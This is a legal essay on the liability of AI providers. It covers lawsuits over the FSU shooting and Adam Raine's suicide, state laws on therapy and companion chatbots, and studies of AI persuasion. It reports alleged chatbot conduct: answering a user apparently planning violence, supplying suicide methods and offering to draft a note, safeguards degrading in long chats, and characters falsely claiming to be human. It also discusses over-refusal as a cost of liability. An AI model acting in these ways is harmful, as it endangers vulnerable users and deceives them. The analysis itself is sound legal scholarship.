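Defamation suits concern false statements, but in the lawsuits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University (FSU), much of what ChatGPT allegedly told the gunman was true, and the harm came from what he did afterwards. American law rarely holds a human speaker responsible in that situation. When it does, it is usually because the speaker wanted the crime to happen or knew it was coming, but nobody at OpenAI appears to have read the conversation.

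### What the victims' families allege

Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, killed two men and wounded five others on its Tallahassee campus on April 17, 2025. One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of a food-service company who was there on business. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI and Ikner in a federal court in Florida in May 2026. Joshi's *Complaint* (2026) draws on chat logs that Florida police obtained, but no jury has tested its account.

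According to the complaint, Ikner used ChatGPT for months for homework, workout plans and dating advice. He told it that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied, and it advised him to find a therapist. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings with it. He asked about guns, how the news media cover such attacks and when a campus building was busy. The last exchanges took place on the day of the shooting. Joshi argues that all this would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was planning an attack. ChatGPT kept answering and did not pass the conversation to a person for review.

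She accuses ChatGPT of encouraging Ikner, by flattering him and feeding his delusions, and of helping him by giving him information. Her evidence shows the help more clearly than the encouragement. The answers she quotes are factual and neutral in tone, while the encouragement appears mostly in her lawyers' descriptions of the conversations.

Her claims against OpenAI include strict product liability, negligent design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment, the rule that makes people liable for lending a car to someone they know is drunk. The failure-to-warn claim looks weak, since a notice on the screen would hardly have stopped Ikner, and Chabba would never have seen it. The design claims are more specific and list measures OpenAI could have taken, such as training software to recognize a user's intent instead of just keywords, and sending high-risk conversations to human reviewers.

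Elizabeth Mall and Madison Askins sued in the same court in July, each with a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. Reese Gourley also sued in August, according to Cross (2026) in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*. A lawyer for Chabba's family called ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator", according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. In criminal law, a conspirator is someone who has agreed to a crime, and a court would struggle to find that a chatbot had agreed to one.

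### Florida's own case

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors read the chat logs. If ChatGPT were a person, he said, "it would be facing charges for murder." He was applying the human standard to ChatGPT, but he left out the state of mind that the law requires of a person. Someone who helps a murderer is generally guilty of murder only if he meant to help the crime happen. A person who answered the same questions without guessing their purpose probably would not be charged.

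On June 1, 2026, the state also filed a civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). Its ten counts include negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, and it seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses* reports that, beyond the shooting, the state accuses the company of encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves and of addicting children to its product. The most conventional claim is the deceptive-practices one, that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing it was dangerous. Because it concerns what people at OpenAI said about ChatGPT, a court can apply the ordinary rules for human speakers without having to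 decide anything about the chatbot's own words.

In September a federal judge sent the case back to the Florida state courts, which settled only which court would hear it (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for an order that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without outside guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). If AI output is protected speech, the request about development would be very hard to defend, because it would hold back all of a future model's answers to prevent a few. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects the suit to give other plaintiffs a playbook and lawmakers a list of things to prohibit, whether Florida wins or loses.

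### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI denied any wrongdoing from the start, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what Ikner was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented it, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October it asked the court to dismiss three of the suits. Its main arguments, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, are that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product. Judge Conway had partly decided the product question the other way in *Garcia*. OpenAI also relies on the First Amendment, but Joshi responds that free speech does not shield the company's conduct, Law360 reports. No court appears to have ruled on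 these motions as of early December 2026.

Whether Joshi is right about conduct depends on which of her claims is at issue. She objects to answers that ChatGPT gave. The free-speech defense is strongest against this claim, because a court that awarded damages for those answers would be penalizing information for its content. She also objects that OpenAI had nobody look at the conversation. A duty to review a chat does not forbid any speech, so the First Amendment is a much weaker defense to that claim. OpenAI's better reply is that American tort law seldom requires anyone to prevent another person's crime.

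The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which California's Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. On December 7, in suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI told the court that it has no such special duty, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The comparison with *Tarasoff* favors OpenAI in the Florida cases too, since nobody alleges that Ikner told ChatGPT about a particular victim. Tarasoff's killer had not named her to his therapist, but he had said enough to make her readily identifiable. But Florida's courts define duty unusually broadly. Under *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992), a business whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take reasonable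 care to reduce it. OpenAI would then have to argue about what was foreseeable and what care was reasonable, and it is harder to win a motion to dismiss on those questions.

### Four rules for people, applied to a chatbot

The comparisons to human speech come from cases about incitement, threats, criminal instructions and suicide. Each depends on a particular person's state of mind or situation, and each fails for a different reason when no person chose the words.

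*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally of taking revenge on the government. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction and held that speech counts as incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawbreaking and is likely to succeed. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the Court protected a protester who had said the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not calling for imminent action. Most of Ikner's conversations happened weeks or months before the shooting, so they would not meet the imminence requirement. The exchanges on the last day might meet it, but they would still not be incitement, because nobody directed those answers at producing a shooting, and the answers Joshi quotes do not advocate one.

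Threats have a lower requirement. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a man had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who had never met him. Colorado convicted him by asking only whether a reasonable person would find the messages threatening. The Supreme Court held that the state also had to prove he was at least reckless about whether others would take his words as threats. The case shows how little fault the Court will accept before a state punishes someone's words, although ChatGPT threatened nobody at FSU.

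If an AI agent emails a stranger a threat that its operator never saw, the stranger is just as frightened as the singer was. The operator may have been careless, but people cannot consciously disregard a risk they have not noticed. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who runs an agent knows it might produce something terrible. But if that general awareness counted as recklessness, nearly every operator and provider would be reckless about nearly every kind of harm, while requiring awareness of the particular message would mean that almost none of them were ever reckless.

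*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) is the best precedent for the FSU plaintiffs because it was about information. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a hired killer who followed it murdered a woman, her son and his nurse in Maryland. A federal appeals court let the families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting murder. OpenAI's argument about factual information is therefore incomplete, because information that is accurate or appears in a book does not always protect whoever supplied it.

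But Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion, that it knew and intended that criminals would use the manual to commit murders. The court warned that the First Amendment might well bar liability if a publisher could merely foresee misuse. OpenAI has made no similar concession, and it trains its models to refuse to help with such crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided and abetted a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms, because the companies had not consciously taken part in the crime. ChatGPT did more than Twitter, since it composed answers for one particular man, but it is no easier to find an OpenAI employee who consciously took part.

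The Massachusetts case *Commonwealth v. Carter* comes closest to a rule that could apply without intent. Michelle Carter, then 17, urged her boyfriend to kill himself. When he became frightened and stopped, she told him by phone to continue and then called nobody for help. The trial judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter on that basis, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. The crime requires wanton or reckless conduct, which a Massachusetts court can find from what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have realized.

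That wording can be met without proving a hidden intention, but the defendant must still have been in a position to recognize the danger. Carter was on the phone and knew what was happening. A reasonable person following Ikner's chats as they unfolded might have recognized the danger, but no one was following them. The judges also stressed how much power Carter had over her vulnerable boyfriend at one moment. Joshi's lawyers would need to show comparable power in months of conversation, most of it about ordinary life.

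If courts apply these rules unchanged, only the gunman is liable, even for answers that would have made a knowing human helper an accomplice. Courts could instead examine what people at OpenAI decided earlier about what to train the model on, how to test it, when to have it refuse and when to alert a human reviewer. They would then ask what a careful company would have done about a foreseeable risk, rather than what someone meant by the words. Human speakers seldom face that question when what they say is true.

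### Ayres and Balkin's "risky agents without intentions"

Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that the law should make this change deliberately. They regard an AI program as an agent that acts on behalf of people but has no intentions. In their view, the people and companies that design, supply or use the program are always the responsible parties. If liability depended on intention, a company could escape it by having software do what an employee used to do. They argue that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they substituted an AI agent for a human one.

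They would borrow two techniques from existing law. One is to treat an AI program as if it intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The other is to judge the people behind the program by an objective standard, regardless of intent. Where the law requires proof that a human acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, it would instead require whoever designs, maintains or runs the AI to take reasonable care. The same standard would apply to AI as to humans where the law already uses negligence, strict liability or a trustee's high standard of care.

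This standard openly treats AI differently from human speakers. Ayres and Balkin justify the difference by looking at why the law considers a speaker's state of mind at all. In *Counterman*, Justice Elena Kagan explained that people who fear a mistaken prosecution will censor themselves, including speech the law permits. Requiring proof of a guilty mind reduces that self-censorship. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They also reject the reply that listeners need the requirement. Nobody excuses a deliberate libel because readers wanted to see it, so they conclude that a listener's interest cannot justify a subjective test for AI.

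A chatbot can't fear lawsuits, but the company that owns it can, and that fear can lead the company to make the chatbot refuse more questions. The argument about listeners also fails because, although readers have no right to a deliberate libel, they lose true answers when a company makes its chatbot refuse too many questions.

Presuming intention is riskier than requiring reasonable care. To support the presumption, Ayres and Balkin cite a rule that people intend results they know to be certain or substantially certain. But a foreseeable result can be extremely unlikely. It is foreseeable that at least one of the millions of people who ask about poisons will be a poisoner, but treating every answer as intended to help him would make *Brandenburg* and *Rice* meaningless. A reasonable care standard is easier to defend because it depends on how likely the harm is and how burdensome it would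 be to prevent.

Ayres and Balkin explain what such care involves only for defamation and copyright. A designer sued over a libel would have to show care in choosing training data, filtering output, and testing and updating the system, and a warning to users would not excuse a bad design. For copyright, they suggest a safe harbor that would protect a company from liability if it had taken a set of reasonable steps, even if some copying still occurred. They point to a December 2023 Senate bill that uses a similar structure for securities law. It would drop the intent requirement but excuse anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

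A safe harbor would suit the FSU cases better than open-ended negligence, because a company could know in advance what it had to do. However, information that could aid violence is harder to filter than libel or copying. A false accusation is harmful wherever it appears, but telling someone when a student union is busy is harmless unless that person plans to attack it. The danger depends on the combination of questions and on who is asking, so a standard of care would have to apply to whole conversations.

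In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose a more selective approach. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, and suggest factors for deciding when a court should treat AI conduct as intentional for a specific legal purpose, without making AI a legal person. The approach seems to fit an agent that pursues a target over days better than a chatbot that answers a user's questions, so it might help Shambaugh more than Joshi.

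### Would the law do this to a book or a librarian?

Opponents of negligence liability point out that courts have refused to impose it on people who supply information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and that product liability law did not apply to the ideas in it. The publisher won even though the book was wrong, and it would have had an even better defense if the book had been correct and a reader had misused it to hurt somebody else.

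A librarian who told Ikner when the student union was busy would be equally safe. If the law made librarians pay whenever a reasonable person might have suspected a visitor, they would start turning away novelists, gun owners with questions about safe storage, and students writing about school shootings. They would lose nothing by refusing, but a single wrong answer could ruin them. A chatbot's provider faces the same imbalance, and its users would rarely find out what a less cautious company would have told them. Volokh accepts a negligence standard in some libel suits, where the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. But libel is already an exception to free speech, unlike accurate information about guns or buildings.

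The librarian comparison is less convincing for the conversation as a whole, because the librarian in it answers a single question from a stranger. ChatGPT allegedly had information that this user was lonely, angry, fascinated by school shootings and enrolled at FSU, and according to Joshi's complaint it could recall earlier conversations, such as one about his becoming a Christian. A librarian who had heard all of that and still helped with the final questions would be harder to defend. Even so, a librarian who had not actually understood the pattern would probably not be liable, however obvious it looked afterwards.

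A duty to detect such patterns would also burden people who have done nothing wrong. If a service had 100 million users, 100 of whom were planning violence, a detector that caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand of the others would flag 90 dangerous people and about 100,000 harmless ones. Sending every alert to the police would be intolerable. Harmless users would lose less if an alert only made the chatbot more cautious or sent the exchange to a trained reviewer, though some would stop confiding in a service that might pass on what they said. Reasonable care could plausibly include these milder responses without requiring a report to the police each time.

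### Raine v. OpenAI and the difference a conversation makes

A suit over the suicide of a 16-year-old in California is a better test of whether a chatbot is like a book, because the danger did not have to be pieced together from scattered questions. Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations* (2025), they allege that over seven months Adam went from asking about homework to talking about suicide, and that ChatGPT presented itself as the one that understood him while drawing him away from his family. They also allege that it gave him information about methods, answered his worry about how his parents would feel in a way that weakened his reasons to live, and offered to draft a note.

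According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI told the court that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death. The company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it.

Goldman told the Daily Journal that the conversations may have First Amendment protection, "just like it's protected to publish a book about suicide." The comparison is fair for general information about suicide, and a rule that kept chatbots from discussing the subject would hurt researchers, worried parents and many people who need to talk. But a book is the same for every reader and cannot detect that one of them is in danger. According to the Raines, Adam repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was in danger, and it composed its next answers in response.

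The 100 referrals matter for that reason, and they help both sides. They show that OpenAI had built a safeguard that often worked, but they also suggest that the system repeatedly detected the risk, which makes it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI similarly says in the Tumbler Ridge suits that ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. A human adviser who had recognized a crisis 100 times and then supplied the means would get little credit for the earlier warnings. The referral count is also hard to interpret unless we know how many messages Adam sent and what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies.

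OpenAI made its most damaging statement in a blog post after the suit, acknowledging that its safeguards can "degrade" in long exchanges, so that ChatGPT may suggest a hotline at first and later give an answer that goes against its own rules. Ayres and Balkin's standard would catch this kind of failure. Engineers can test for it before release, and a court can ask whether they did. The court would not have to decide which views about suicide a chatbot may express. Books don't have this problem, because their text doesn't change the longer someone reads.

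But human conversation does not automatically bring liability. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who had killed himself sued the pastors who had counseled him. California's Supreme Court held that counselors who are not therapists have no general duty to prevent a suicide, partly because such a duty would discourage people from offering help. If the Raines complained only that ChatGPT had failed to rescue Adam, they would be asking more of it than the law requires of a pastor who knew him.

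The Raines' stronger claim is that ChatGPT actively helped their son after he had disclosed what he intended. *Carter* shows that a person isn't excused for such help merely because it was given in a private conversation. OpenAI would therefore be held to nearly the same standard in practice if it had a duty to build a system that stops assisting users once they plainly say they mean to kill themselves or someone else, although its liability would rest on negligent design instead of a guilty mind. This duty would help the Raines more than Joshi, unless the logs show that Ikner told ChatGPT his plan, because by Joshi's own account someone still had to infer it.

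## Laws that restrict AI therapy and companion chatbots

The Raines are asking a court to decide, after a death, what a careful company would have built. State legislatures have begun to set such standards in advance. Illinois bans companies from offering AI therapy, while California allows companion chatbots but gives their operators duties that a human friend does not have. Supporters of both laws argue that people who are young, lonely or in crisis need special protection.

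### What Illinois forbids and allows

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* took effect in August 2025. It requires licensed professionals to conduct any therapy offered or advertised to the public in the state, and it expressly applies this rule to AI services on the internet.

The Act also limits how licensed therapists may use AI. They may not let it:

- make therapeutic decisions on its own
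- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce treatment plans or recommendations that the therapist has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapeutic communication includes offering empathy to someone in distress, so a therapist could not even give clients a chatbot that comforted them between sessions.

Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, process bills, keep therapy notes, look for trends in anonymized records and organize referrals, as long as they take full responsibility for the results. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must explain in writing what the AI will be used for and get the client's consent. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

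The Act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. After a hearing, a state department can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances.

The self-help exception may leave a large gap in the Act. A company that advertises an "AI therapist" clearly breaks the law, but it is less clear whether a company does so when its general chatbot answers questions about grief. The Act defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, which could cover such answers. The company could reply that it offers no such service and that its chatbot is a self-help resource. If regulators agree, the Act will mainly remove products built for therapy, and people in distress will turn to general chatbots instead.

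By late October 2026, six states had laws aimed at AI therapy or mental-health chatbots, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey on an app maker's website. Rhode Island copied Illinois's law almost word for word, and Vermont passed its own version. Nevada forbids providers to present an AI system as a therapist or doctor, or to program one specifically for mental health care. Tennessee bars only advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional. Utah permits mental-health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are not human. Becker's Hospital Review's *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (2026) gives a higher count, perhaps because it defines a ban differently.

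California's legislature passed a bill meant to let AI support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, explained this aim to Ibarra in *As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026). Moen found no federal statute.

### Is an unlicensed chatbot like an unlicensed person?

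States mostly regulate human therapists' speech indirectly. They require training for a license, which a disciplinary board can revoke. A client can sue for malpractice but must prove that the therapist fell below the standard of care and caused an injury. Therapists also owe their clients loyalty, which means keeping their secrets and not exploiting their trust. A friend who gives the same advice has none of these professional duties.

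Illinois appears to apply the same rule to AI as to people, since an unlicensed person may not offer therapy there either. Representative Barbara Hernandez, who backed the bill, said that a provider who only pretended to have medical training would rightly face serious consequences, and that the people behind a chatbot that imitated a doctor should too, according to Illinois House Democrats' *Rep Barbara Hernandez Backs AI Healthcare Reform Bill* (2025). Pennsylvania has gone further toward parity by using its existing law. It sued over psychiatrist characters on Character.AI, alleging unlicensed practice of medicine, according to Ruttenberg's *Pennsylvania Just Sued a Chatbot for Practicing Medicine Without a License* (2026).

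In practice, though, the Illinois rule is stricter for AI. Only individuals can hold a license, so a chatbot cannot get one however well it performs, while an unqualified person can study and qualify. Someone who has recovered from addiction may also offer peer support without a license, and a priest may counsel parishioners, but neither exception covers a chatbot that offers the same encouragement.

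The limits on licensed therapists' use of AI are the strictest compared with the rules for humans. Human trainees normally see clients under supervision before they qualify, but an Illinois therapist may not let a chatbot communicate therapeutically with a client, even if she reads every message before the client does.

### Talk therapy as speech in *Chiles v. Salazar*

A challenge to these laws would probably begin with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado who offers only talk therapy, objected to a state law that barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The lower courts had treated the law as a regulation of professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally, so they applied the most lenient test.

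In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the state could not turn her speech into conduct by calling it a treatment. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, since it let her support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted to avoid one. The Court sent the case back for much stricter review.

Colorado argued that states had always regulated substandard care. Gorsuch answered that licensing laws traditionally set qualifications and do not dictate a professional's opinions. He added that malpractice law leaves room for disagreement because it requires proof of injury. Under its law, however, Colorado could punish Chiles without showing that she had hurt anyone.

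Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, thought the majority had misunderstood the purpose of a therapist's words, which she described as a tool of treatment. She quoted the view that in medical practice "we insist upon competence, not debate" (*Chiles v. Salazar*, edited by Barnett and Blackman, 2026).

Illinois has a better defense than Colorado had, because its Act concerns who is qualified to give treatment and takes no side on anything a client might discuss. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote separately that health-care laws that restrict content but not viewpoint may not need the strictest review, because they may pose little risk that the government is suppressing ideas. The Court left that question open.

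But the Act probably does restrict content, because regulators have to look at what a conversation is about in order to distinguish therapy from small talk. Illinois can't easily rely on tradition either. Gorsuch noted that the first state bill to license counselors apparently dated only from 1976, too recent to help Colorado.

A chatbot company would still have to show that its product's output is speech, or that users have a right to receive it. A therapist who wrote exercises and had a chatbot guide her clients through them could bring a simpler case. The Act would restrict how she communicates with her own clients, so she would not need to show either.

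*Chiles* could also loosen the rules for unlicensed people, and a parity standard would then loosen them for AI. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld Florida's licensing law against a challenge by Heather Del Castillo, a health coach who had sold diet advice without a license. The court treated her advice as professional conduct, but that reasoning now looks doubtful. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* predicts many challenges to limits on what professionals may say. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on a free-speech challenge to the Illinois Act.

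### What the trials found

If a court applied strict scrutiny, Illinois would have to show that a ban was the least restrictive way to prevent serious harm. The evidence so far supports supervision better than a ban.

Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College developed Therabot and ran the best-known trial of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. They randomly assigned 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to use Therabot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Among people with depression, scores on a symptom scale fell by an average of 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. For anxiety, the falls were 2.3 and 0.1 points. Therabot users spent more than six hours with the chatbot on average and rated their relationship with it about as highly as patients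 rate theirs with human therapists.

These are large benefits, but people on a waiting list receive neither treatment nor attention, so the trial cannot show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate answer, such as medical advice. The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, unlike an app that someone uses alone. An Illinois therapist could not offer this supervised arrangement to clients.

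Another chatbot, Tessa, shows how quickly a trial result can go out of date. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at risk of eating disorders to use Tessa or wait. Those who used it became slightly less worried about their weight and shape, and the difference lasted six months. That version gave answers that people had written in advance. The company running Tessa later added generative AI, and in 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association took the chatbot offline after users reported that it had given them dieting advice.

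Evidence of harm comes mostly from tests and individual cases, because nobody can ethically assign people in crisis to an unsafe chatbot. Jared Moore and colleagues (2025) gave several models short messages that showed signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. The models answered inappropriately about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 7 percent for human therapists. Current models are much stronger than those in the study, and testing single messages reveals little about how a model responds over months of conversation. The comparison with therapists also leaves out the many people who would realistically get no help otherwise.

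### Professional advice and accountability

Barthold considers bans on expert advice from AI unconstitutional and cruel. He mainly criticizes a New York bill, S7263, which would bar chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed practice of medicine, law, psychology and other professions. Under the bill, a chatbot could hardly explain a statute or suggest questions to ask a doctor. Barthold argues that poor people would lose the most, because AI gives them advice they could not otherwise afford, while the professions would be rid of a cheap competitor.

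He is less certain about Utah's law, but he worries that there is no clear line between life advice and therapy. A company facing penalties might make its chatbot refuse to talk whenever a user mentions being unhappy. He would accept a law that banned false claims of having a license, banned deception that discourages people from seeing a doctor, and perhaps required a notice about the limits of the advice. Tennessee's law is close to the first of these, and it resembles the rule that people may not pretend to be psychologists.

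Supporters of a ban can reply that a license is valuable mainly because it makes therapists accountable when something goes wrong. A board can discipline a therapist or end her career, and an injured client can sue her for malpractice. None of this can happen to a chatbot, and no one bound by a professional code has promised to keep what users tell it confidential.

This is a good argument against treating a chatbot as a therapist's colleague, but a weaker one for banning it, because the law can hold its provider responsible instead. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor is already suing the company over medical advice that he says delayed his treatment for a blood clot in the lungs. A state could also fine a provider or order it to withdraw a model, which would stop every copy at once. Lawmakers can also extend a therapist's duty of loyalty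 to the company. Utah, for example, forbids companies from selling users' health information or messages, and from using those messages to target advertisements.

The provider lacks a clear standard of care. A malpractice court can ask other therapists what they would have done, but chatbot designers don't yet form a comparable profession. States could fill this gap by approving therapy chatbots as regulators approve medical devices, based on trial evidence and with a new review after major changes. That would give AI something like a route to a license, and the new review would have caught the change to Tessa. Requiring approval before release would itself face a First Amendment challenge, since courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to speak, but it would be less restrictive than a ban that applies regardless of the evidence.

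### California's duties for companion chatbots

The California Legislature's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers a much larger group of products. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over time. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or productivity, most game characters, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably meets the definition, even though many people use it only for work.

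The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending the California Business and Professions Code*. If a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is artificial. The operator must also maintain and publish a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

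If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI, then repeat this and suggest a break at least every three hours. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling a minor to engage in sexual conduct. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The Illinois Act, by contrast, contains no right to sue, as Moen notes. New York had passed similar transparency and safety rules earlier in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). By October 2026, eleven states had companion-chatbot laws.

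SB 243 holds operators to a stricter standard than a friend or even the pastors in *Nally*. A friend need not mention a hotline, and the pastors had no general duty to prevent a suicide. The stricter standard is easier to justify for a company that sells companionship to millions of people and can test its product in advance. The duty to prevent harmful content matters more than the duty to make referrals, since ChatGPT allegedly gave Adam Raine dangerous answers despite referring him to help.

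The protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user's age, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 20 is treated as an adult. Closing this gap would require checking everyone's age, which would burden adults and end their anonymity.

### How far vulnerability justifies a stricter rule

The law already protects vulnerable people by barring therapists from exploiting clients and adults from sending sexual messages to children. A rule that bars companion chatbots from doing the same things holds them to the same standard as people. A Minnesota bill, a Virginia bill and the federal GUARD Act would go further and keep minors away from companion chatbots entirely.

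Barthold objects that minors have strong free-speech rights too. In *Brown*, the Supreme Court refused to let California restrict children's access to violent video games merely because legislators thought the games unsuitable. He says a teenager may use a companion chatbot for role-play, religious discussion or emotional support, and that a ban would stop all of this to prevent some harmful exchanges. He criticizes a Michigan bill that would keep chatbots from prioritizing "validation" of a minor's beliefs, arguing that nobody could tell how much agreement was too much. But he is open to a rule against persuading a minor to commit suicide, and thinks a ban on sexually explicit exchanges with minors would probably be lawful.

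Research on companion use does not yet support a general ban. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks and randomly varied whether they typed or spoke and what they talked about. Heavier daily users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less social with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot and included no children, whom the proposed bans are meant to protect.

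Barthold is skeptical even of reminders that a chatbot is not human, and asks how stupid lawmakers think children are. Most teenagers surely know what they are talking to. But according to the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death, Character.AI's characters often insisted they were real people when users asked. A law against chatbots claiming to be human when asked would be easier to defend than one requiring a notice every three hours, because it would apply when a child was in doubt.

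## Experiments on how persuasive AI is compared with people

The laws on therapy and companion chatbots protect users who may be especially easy to hurt. A broader argument for stricter rules, meant to protect everyone, is that AI speech is more powerful than human speech, so the law should be more cautious about it. This argument combines three claims: AI changes more minds than a human making the same case, it can tailor its words to each reader, and it makes persuasive messages cheap enough to produce that they could flood public debate. Researchers have good evidence that AI changes more minds in long written conversations, but weaker evidence about tailoring and flooding.

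### AI against amateurs, debaters and canvassers

In a typical experiment, people say how far they agree with a political statement, chat with a person or an AI system that argues for one side, and then answer again. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used quiz questions instead, because these have right answers. They recruited 1,242 people online. Some took a ten-question quiz for money, while others earned money by persuading quiz takers to choose a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, tried to persuade another group of quiz takers.

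Quiz takers gave the answer their persuader argued for 67.5 percent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 percent when it was a person. The gap was widest for wrong answers, where Claude succeeded 45.7 percent of the time and human persuaders 35.4 percent. But Claude's advantage shrank by about one percentage point with each question. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards. Another model, DeepSeek v3, had no clear overall advantage over human persuaders.

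*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with much more skilled persuaders than paid amateurs. It used almost 19,000 conversations with 6,923 people who did not know whether they were talking to a human. On a 100-point scale of agreement with British policy proposals, AI moved people about 13 points toward its side, compared with 4.7 points for ordinary people and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved people 8.3 points, even though they had helped choose the subjects, had spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win £1,000. When 43 of the debaters came back after practicing against the AI that had beaten them, they moved people 9.7 points.

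The researchers also tested why AI won. Debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54 words per message, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. The AI's advantage over them therefore appears to come from fitting far more material into the same conversation, about 37 checkable claims against 12 for the restricted version, rather than from writing better short messages. Few people argue with world-champion debaters, though, and even the restricted version did much better than ordinary people.

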